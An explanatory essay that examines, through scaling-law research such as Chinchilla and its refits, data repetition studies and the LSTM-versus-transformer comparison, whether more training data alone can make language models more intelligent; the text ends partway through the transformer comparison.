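# Can more training data alone make an AI model more intelligent, or does that take a new architecture?

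## The argument and the terms it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since about 2018, developers have made these models far more capable, largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, while the basic design has changed comparatively little. Some researchers expect this approach to produce general intelligence, the all-round ability that people have. Others think it keeps adding to the models' knowledge without improving their ability to learn, and that real progress will take a different design.

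The sceptics' reasoning is easier to examine as a numbered argument:

1. More training data gives a model more knowledge and more practised skills.
2. General intelligence is the ability to learn and to handle new problems, which is different from having knowledge and skills.
3. A model's architecture, the fixed plan of its network, sets how much of that ability the model has.
4. Therefore a model that gets more data but keeps its architecture only seems more intelligent.

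The argument that more training data alone can't make a model more intelligent often comes with an analogy to people, in which the brain's design corresponds to the architecture and a lifetime of experience to the training data. Adults keep learning for decades, yet their measured intelligence stabilizes after childhood. A lawyer of fifty knows more law than she did at twenty-five, but nobody concludes from this that she has become more intelligent.

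The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where "sets" is ambiguous. If architecture fixes the exact level of the ability, data cannot raise it and the conclusion follows. If architecture only fixes a ceiling, data can raise the ability up to that ceiling, and we would need to find out how close today's models are to it. The analogy has a similar gap. Children get cleverer while they are both growing and learning, so the later levelling-off does not show which of the two caused the rise.

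### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview of the debate (the publication shares its name with an architecture described below).

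*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop that starts with random parameters. The network receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "the cat jumped on the", and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A loss function then measures how wrong the prediction was. For language models, the loss on one token is normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A learning algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. After training, developers measure the average loss on text they held back, where a network that had merely memorised its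 training text would do badly.

This loop does not change the architecture, which is the set of operations the network performs and the way its parts connect. Developers choose the architecture before training starts. Nearly all of today's language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes all the lists, in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's list with information from other tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

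After training, developers usually freeze the parameters. The model can then learn a new task only from the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. So a "good learner" may mean either a network that needs little text during training or a finished model that needs few examples in its prompt. Much of the dispute over premise 3 depends on which meaning people have in mind.

### Five things a developer can change

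- The data: how much text, code, imagery or video goes into training, and how varied it is.
- The model's size, meaning the number of parameters. Strictly speaking, extra layers alter the network's plan, but researchers usually count a taller stack of the same layers as a bigger model of the same architecture.
- The architecture, for instance by replacing attention with another operation or adding a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next.
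- The training method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems. A program marks the attempts, and the learning algorithm moves the parameters towards the ones that passed.
- The computation spent while answering. A model can write out intermediate steps before it commits itself, and a longer chain of steps means more computation for the same question.

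A developer who keeps the architecture can still change the other four, so "no new architecture" does not mean "data alone". People on both sides treat the two as the same. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That progress is evidence against the view that the transformer was already exhausted, but it is not evidence that more text would have produced the same gains.

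The opposite mistake is to treat weaker gains from more data as proof that AI needs a new architecture. In early 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, pointed to new models that still made elementary errors after enormous increases in computing power (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). He also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had described extra computation at answering time as the next thing to scale. Marcus expected this to help for a while on some kinds of problem, especially mathematics and coding, where developers can generate verified data in bulk. If he was right, more data and bigger models were no longer bringing the gains they once did. But a transformer can use extra computation at answering time without a change in architecture.

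"Architecture" might also include the software around the network. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus examined leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 3,167-line component, with 486 branch points, that matches patterns by explicit rules. He concluded that the product is better because it is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with hand-written logic, and not because of scale. Even if the rules matter, it is unclear what they show about premise 3, since the network inside such a product can be an ordinary transformer. If "architecture" covers the whole product, almost every useful AI system has already changed its architecture, and the premise becomes much easier to satisfy than the sceptics intended.

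### Two meanings of general intelligence

Premise 2 is only one possible definition of intelligence. In 2007, the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions into one: an agent's ability to achieve its goals in many different environments. If this means broad competence, intelligence depends on what a system can do. A model that has learned law, chemistry and programming from its data is then more generally intelligent than one that has learned only law, however much training that took. On this reading the argument fails, because more data can broaden a model's competence.

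The sceptics need the other reading, and its best-known statement comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose two programs begin with the same knowledge of an unfamiliar game, and one reaches a certain standard after fifty games, the other after five million. By Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, though they now play equally well. He chose this definition because, he argued, an engineer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill, so skill alone reveals little about the system.

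Chollet built the distinction into a formal model in which an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program". During training, the skill program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the intelligent system uses the feedback to revise itself and produce a new skill program. Evaluation uses only the final skill program, which no longer changes, and skill is defined as its average score. In one of Chollet's examples, the intelligent system is a procedure that builds and trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network.

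When this is applied to language models, the result depends on what counts as the intelligent system. If it is the developer's whole training procedure, then training on twice the text produces a better skill program but does not make the system more intelligent. That makes the argument's conclusion true almost by definition, but not premise 3, because the procedure includes the learning algorithm as well as the architecture, and a better algorithm would also make the system more intelligent. If the intelligent system is instead the finished model, learning from its prompt, then its efficiency can be measured, and more training data might improve it. The comparison must then count whatever the model absorbed in training among its priors, which is hard to do for a model that was trained on much of the internet.

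Psychologists have an older pair of terms for a similar contrast. In Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory, crystallised intelligence is knowledge and skill built up through experience, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that learned habits do not cover. As Chollet observes, we can safely infer the second from the first in human beings. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it, and could presumably have learned much else. The inference fails for a machine that became equally strong in some other way. A moderate form of the sceptical view holds that language models have some fluid intelligence, but much less than a person with the same exam results would have, because they make up the difference with knowledge.

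The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", the usual name for needing little data, is probably a crude label for several abilities. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours may not draw on the same ones as working out the rule of a puzzle. Chollet himself offered his definition as one that researchers could use, not as the only true one.

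### Who holds what

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to making this argument as stated. Transformer quotes him from shortly before he left the company: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description that leaves out detail, and predicts at that level rather than predicting every word or pixel. LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, and his start-up AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars to pursue the idea. The proposal changes the data and the training method as well as the architecture, so even its success would not show which change was responsible.

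In July 2026, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Some people saw superintelligence in the result. LeCun replied that a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, while fully autonomous driving remains unsolved after billions of hours of training data, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader objected that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. By Chollet's accounting the objection is fair, because those years of seeing and moving belong among the learner's priors. The gap is probably still large, but smaller than the 20-hour figure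 suggests.

Marcus did not change his mind either. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result genuinely amazing but compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little outside chess. He stressed Alpöge's guidance, the proof-checking language Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, none of which has an equivalent in medicine or business. Claude may have depended less on guidance than Marcus implies. In the announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work to the right starting point and then says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's doubt about generality is harder to dismiss. A month earlier, when OpenAI released a batch of new mathematical results,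 Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, but complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its architecture or training that would help anyone judge.

Chollet's position has changed, but he has not moved closer to the defenders of scale. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises his view that ever larger pretraining (the initial next-token stage) barely improved performance on his puzzle test, and that the turning point came in 2024 with systems that adapt while they answer. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet accepts that a system that passes the first version of the test has at least some fluid intelligence. Yet in the abstract of a later talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he still maintained that large-scale pretraining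 had reached a plateau on true generalisation. He therefore agrees with premises 1 and 2 but gives much less support to premise 3, since adapting while answering does not require a new architecture.

The writer Gwern rejects premise 3 more directly. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains may generalise so well because they are enormous relative to their experience and learn in large, noisy steps, performing poorly for a long time before they settle on a general solution. If so, the remedy would be a much bigger network and a different training method.

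The opposing view is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a model's abilities grow as developers use more computation to train it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version, that loss on held-back text falls along a regular curve as training computation grows, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Marcus and his opponents can agree on the weak version but have argued for years about the strong one. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, stated its strongest form in a May 2022 post that Marcus quotes: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

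Those who think more data can make a model more intelligent argue that data supplies more than knowledge. A model cannot memorise text it has not seen, so to predict that text well it has to find the regularities that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that doing this well enough means understanding the reality behind the words. Experiments partly support him. Researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, a transformer predicted driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, but the map researchers recovered from it contained impossible streets. Learning to predict can therefore give a model an internal representation of the world, but that representation can be wrong even when the predictions are good.

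Some of the defenders have since become less sure. Sutskever now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to "the age of research". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Others became more confident after the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields and that models needed context and specialised knowledge there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Zvi quotes, made the narrower claim that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether they carry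 over even that far. The proof is very strong evidence of what the model, mathematician and proof checker can do together, but it does not separate the contributions of data, training method and architecture.

### What would count as evidence

Premise 1 matters to the argument only if data adds just knowledge and skill. The way to test this is to add data while keeping the model and training method fixed, then try the model on kinds of problems that the data did not contain. Improvement on these problems would count against the sceptics, while improvement only on familiar kinds would support them. It would also count against them if a network switched from memorised answers to a general rule once its data became more varied. *Large language models are general but not that general* offers the sceptics informal support. It argues that developers get much of a model's breadth by preparing data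 domain by domain and building practice environments for narrow sets of tasks, whereas people generalise further from much less.

Tests of this kind need a rule, set in advance, for what counts as unfamiliar. A sceptic can say after any failure that the problem lay outside the training data, but *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* points out that this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly object that supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis do not say which abilities will appear or when.

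Premise 2 is a choice of definition, so no experiment can refute it, but evidence can show whether the choice makes a practical difference. If models that know more also do better on new problems, and all their scores rise together, the distinction matters much less. It would matter a great deal if models kept gaining knowledge without getting better at new problems.

The most direct support for premise 3 would be a change of architecture that made a network learn markedly more from the same text with the same amount of computation. A mathematical proof that transformers cannot solve some class of problems would also support it, provided that letting the model take extra steps when answering did not remove the limit. Any large gain on unfamiliar problems from an unchanged architecture would count against the premise, whether the gain came from size, training method or more computation when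 answering. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a sceptical source, makes a testable prediction that the approach behind language models is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from only millions of tokens, and that any system that manages it will have abandoned that approach.

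## More data for a model of fixed size

For years, developers have run the first half of the test that premise 1 calls for by giving an otherwise unchanged model more text. They do this mainly to save money, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They train many small models, record the loss of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss of a large one. The formula also gives a limit on how far more text can lower the loss of a model of fixed size. Measuring how much that reduction improves the model's abilities takes different experiments.

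### The first scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages, then measured the loss on held-out pages. When text was plentiful, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. When the model was large and text was scarce, it fell in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%.

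These trends held only while the other quantity was not in short supply. If the developers kept the model fixed and added text, or the reverse, returns diminished. A model eight times larger needed roughly five times the text to avoid a penalty. The network's proportions mattered much less: a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. (Replacing the transformer with another type of network is a different matter.)

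Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field similarly increased model size far more than training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had been.

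In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind then found that these models were too big for their data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so a model measured partway through a long run did worse than it would have in a run planned to end at that point. When the DeepMind team matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found it best to increase model size and text in equal proportion.

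To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had nearly the same design as Gopher and used the same compute, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to mathematics, it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher. In this case, the extra data more than made up for the smaller size.

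### The Chinchilla formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to the results.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text such as "The cat jumped on the" has several reasonable continuations. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer that has only N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. For a model of fixed size, only this last term shrinks as the data grows.

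The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Training on ten times as much text would multiply the data term by 10^−0.28, or 0.52, and lower the loss to about 1.86. Unlimited text would remove the data term and leave a loss of about 1.77.

These differences look small because most of the loss is unavoidable. At a loss of 1.94, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (the geometric mean over the text). That probability rises to 17% at 1.77 and just over 18% at the floor of 1.69. By this estimate, unlimited text would remove about two-thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss.

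### How far data alone can take a model

The formula also gives the value of unlimited data in terms of model size. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a 1% larger model has to make do with 1% less text. The extra parameters lower the size term by α% of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

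αA/N^α = βB/D^β

A model trained at this point is "compute-optimal". Its data term is α/β times its size term, so its total avoidable loss is (1 + α/β)·A/N^α. If the developer now supplies unlimited text, only A/N^α remains. A compute-optimal model *k* times larger would have an avoidable loss of (1 + α/β)·A/(kN)^α. Setting the two equal gives

k = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

which is 10.4 with the published exponents. However much text a compute-optimal model gets, then, it can only reach the loss of a compute-optimal model about ten times larger. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was more than a hundredfold.

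The same reasoning shows how far size can stand in for data. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, and the model can reach the original loss with less text, by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 8.5. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that larger models are more sample-efficient. The formula puts a limit on this advantage, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that size alone cannot make models learn as efficiently as people.

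These limits apply to size and data separately, which matters for premise 3. A developer can increase both without changing the architecture, and under the formula the loss then approaches E. The formula therefore implies a ceiling for a transformer of a given size but none for transformers in general. Such a general ceiling could still exist, because E is the loss that the fit doesn't attribute to limited size or data. If all transformers shared a weakness that neither could fix, its effect would be included in E and treated as part of the unpredictability of text.

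### What later fits changed

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 245 data points from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied using about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 and their other two methods gave similar results to that. One cause was rounding, because writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

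Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and restores the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. With these constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97. Ten times the text lowers it to 1.93 and unlimited text to 1.90, so extra data lowers the loss about half as much as the published constants suggested. With unlimited text, a compute-optimal model would only match one 6.8 times larger, while unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 7.1. By this fit, a 70-billion-parameter model could not beat a model of about 480 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, however much text it was trained on.

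The 20-to-1 ratio has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. The formula has held up less well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports almost the same exponents as Besiroglu and colleagues but says the formula fits relatively poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic bias in another of the three original methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget.

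A more basic problem is that the formula adds the size and data terms, which assumes that the benefit of extra text does not depend on the size of the model. Researchers at Meta tested this on two large sets of training runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The formula's errors were largest for big models with little text and small models with a great deal, which are the lopsided cases that matter for the bounds. Their alternative is

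L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

where *k* is now an extra constant, between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main fits. On one set of runs, this cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found support for such an interaction in a separate set of runs.

The extra exponent does not change the compute-optimal condition, so the formulas for the bounds still apply, though the fitted α and β differ:

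| Fit | α | β | Unlimited data equals a compute-optimal model larger by | Unlimited parameters cut the data needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 10.4× | 8.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 6.8× | 7.1× |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 6.5× | 7.7× |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.9× | 2.7× |

The later fits all predict less improvement from data alone than the published constants did. But infinite data is far beyond any experiment, and fits that agree on the measured runs can disagree badly beyond them. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for formulas that matched four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these formulas differed by factors of between 14 and 146 in how much compute a given loss would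 take. The floor, E, is just as uncertain. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues' fit put E at 0.03, while the additive formula put it at 0.45. They warn against taking the lower figure to mean that there is no floor, because none of their runs came close enough to it. The bounds are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

They also apply only to models that start out compute-optimal. Companies often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and such a model has already gained most of what data can offer. For example, by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, unlimited further text would lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens by only 0.03. A model of unlimited size could match the smaller model's current loss with about 90 billion tokens. That is over 150 times fewer, whereas the saving is at most eightfold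 when the smaller model is compute-optimal.

### Reading the same text again

The supply of text is limited, but developers who run short can train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how this repetition affects performance. In one comparison, they trained two models of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. One was trained on text with no repetition, and the other on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The final loss of the second model was only 0.5% higher.

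More repetition brought steadily less. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, D′ nearly equals the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at U·(1 + R*), so it can never exceed about 16 times U.

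Chai and Xiong (2026) argue in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that the rule of four passes is too simple. They compared each run on repeated text with a single pass over the same text and with a run of the same length on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives roughly five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. On a fixed collection of text, bigger models tolerated less repetition. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion, and further passes raised the loss on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot represent this increase, because it allows repeated tokens to become worthless but not harmful.

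A second pass over the same text lowers the loss almost as much as new text would, even though it contains no new facts. This bears on premise 1, because some of the improvement counted as "more data" in the formula must come from more training. A sceptic could reply that a model misses many facts on the first pass and learns them on the second, and these experiments don't rule that out.

One way to separate the two is to train on material that has structure but contains no facts about the world. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tried this with nested brackets and with patterns generated by cellular automata (grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule). When they added this material before 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, the models became better at predicting the text, so they had learned something useful from data without facts.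 However, the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens, and when total compute was fixed, repeating the real text worked better than adding synthetic material.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss might mean only that a model is better at imitating its training text. Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence that it means more. They trained models on web pages linked from Reddit and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. As the loss on web pages fell, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell by about the same amount, though it stayed higher. The improvement therefore carried over to a different kind of text, though hardly to a new kind of problem.

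For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, with the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 sets of questions, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, school exams and mathematical word problems. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on more text performed like a larger one trained on less, provided their losses were equal. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on a preset amount of text, gave the same result, as did nearly all the published figures for Meta's LLaMA models.

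Du and colleagues did not find that the larger of two models with equal loss did better on the mathematical problems and worse on the general knowledge. We would expect that pattern if size made a model more intelligent while data only made it better informed, so its absence is evidence against that view.

They also found that on the two exam sets and the two sets of word problems, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. (Losses depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, so this 2.2 is not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.) A model of fixed size could therefore go from guessing to solving some word problems just by training on more text.

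Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. "Emergent abilities" originally meant abilities that large models have and small ones lack entirely. One objection is that size is the wrong variable. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Another objection, from Rylan Schaeffer and others, is that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its accuracy per token rises smoothly from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a gradual improvement looks sudden.

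Du and colleagues tested this objection on the two exam sets by measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount, and still found the threshold. The multiple-choice format does not explain it either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start. So the jump on the exams does not seem to come from the scoring. The cause is less clear for the word problems, because Du and colleagues counted only exact answers there.

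Neither side of this dispute gives the sceptics much support, because the architecture is unchanged whether the ability arrives suddenly or gradually. The sceptics have a stronger argument about the tests. Exams and school mathematics reward knowledge and practised methods, and a training set of trillions of tokens contains many similar questions. Equal scores at equal loss show that size and data are largely interchangeable for familiar problems like these.

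### Knowledge and code

How well more data makes up for a smaller model depends somewhat on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance of size and data depends on what a model is for. At each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes, from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using less text for the larger ones. They then measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 sets of questions. Some sets tested factual knowledge and the others tested programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. They formed their hypotheses on one half of the material and checked them on the other.

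For a given compute budget, larger models trained on less text did best on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best at programming. The training mixture seems to account for only part of this difference. It was 58% factual documents and only 20% code, so a model needed a lot of text to see enough code. Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%, though only at the smallest compute budget. More code in the mixture raised the best model size for programming, but when they compared the two skills at equal shares, knowledge still needed considerably more parameters. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, because a model has to store each capital city or date separately, while one rule of syntax covers many lines of code.

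The result also qualifies Du and colleagues' finding. If scores depended only on overall loss, the same model size would be best for every skill at a given budget. Size and data must therefore affect scores slightly differently even when loss is equal. The differences may be too small to see in plots of exam scores, particularly since performance changes little near the best size.

Roberts and colleagues found that parameters limited what a model could store, while further text helped most with code. This is nearly the reverse of what Premise 1 might lead one to expect, since it associates data with knowledge and so suggests that programming would depend more on the model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a limited supply of English text worked like doubling the data, even on tests that involved only ordinary language, so the code must have taught the models something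 other than facts about Python. But programming is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Roberts and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to a reference answer, and a model can raise that probability either by learning how programmers usually write or by getting better at working out what a program should do.

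## Replacing the LSTM with the transformer

Researchers have also run the opposite experiment, changing the network while keeping the text and compute comparable. The best-measured case is the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading type of network for language before 2017, to the transformer. If architecture matters as much as premise 3 implies, the effect should be easiest to see here.

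### How the two networks read a sentence

Suppose a network is given the words "The dogs that live behind the old bakery" and has to predict the next one. The choice between "bark" and "barks" depends on "dogs", although "bakery" is much nearer.

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At token *t*, it updates each number in the list:

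cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the old value and gₜ is new content, which the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The factors fₜ and iₜ are "gates" between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value stays and how much of the new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the memory affects the prediction. By the time the LSTM has processed "bakery", whatever it stored about "dogs" has gone through six more updates. If each update kept 90% of it, about half would be left. With training, the gates can keep such information for longer, but the memory stays the same size however long the text is.

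In a transformer, attention gives each token direct access to the earlier ones. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. To update "bakery", it scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the query of "bakery". It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. If training has produced a key for "dogs" that matches the query well, information about "dogs" reaches "bakery" in one step, even if the words are six hundred tokens apart.

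The second difference is that a transformer processes the tokens of a training text in parallel, whereas an LSTM must finish the ninth token before it can start on the tenth. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text for a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from token to token), but not for attention. Graphics processors perform thousands of calculations at once, so transformers make much fuller use of them. The drawback is that attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

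### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare the two networks by how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the LSTM needs compute C and the transformer needs only C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 20 means that the transformer needs a twentieth of the compute. Since f can vary with C, the gain may be larger in a large training run than in a small one.

The measure counts arithmetic operations, not the time they take, so it leaves out the transformer's advantage in parallel processing, which was a large part of its appeal in practice.

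Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, from hundreds of published language models, that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which improvements were responsible. The researchers changed one component at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

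Most of the differences were small. A newer method of encoding word order improved on the original by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) gave a factor of 1.17. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, gave a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual modern training algorithm, improved on plain gradient descent by a factor of 1.67. The schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than a 5% difference.

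Multiplying such figures overstates the total. The product of the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, was 21.7, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at that loss. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping single parts makes each one look more important than it was.

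### A gap that widens with scale

For their main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on web pages: modern transformers, "retro" transformers without four refinements made since 2017, and single-layer LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team trained every model on 40 tokens of text per parameter and tuned the learning rate separately for each family.

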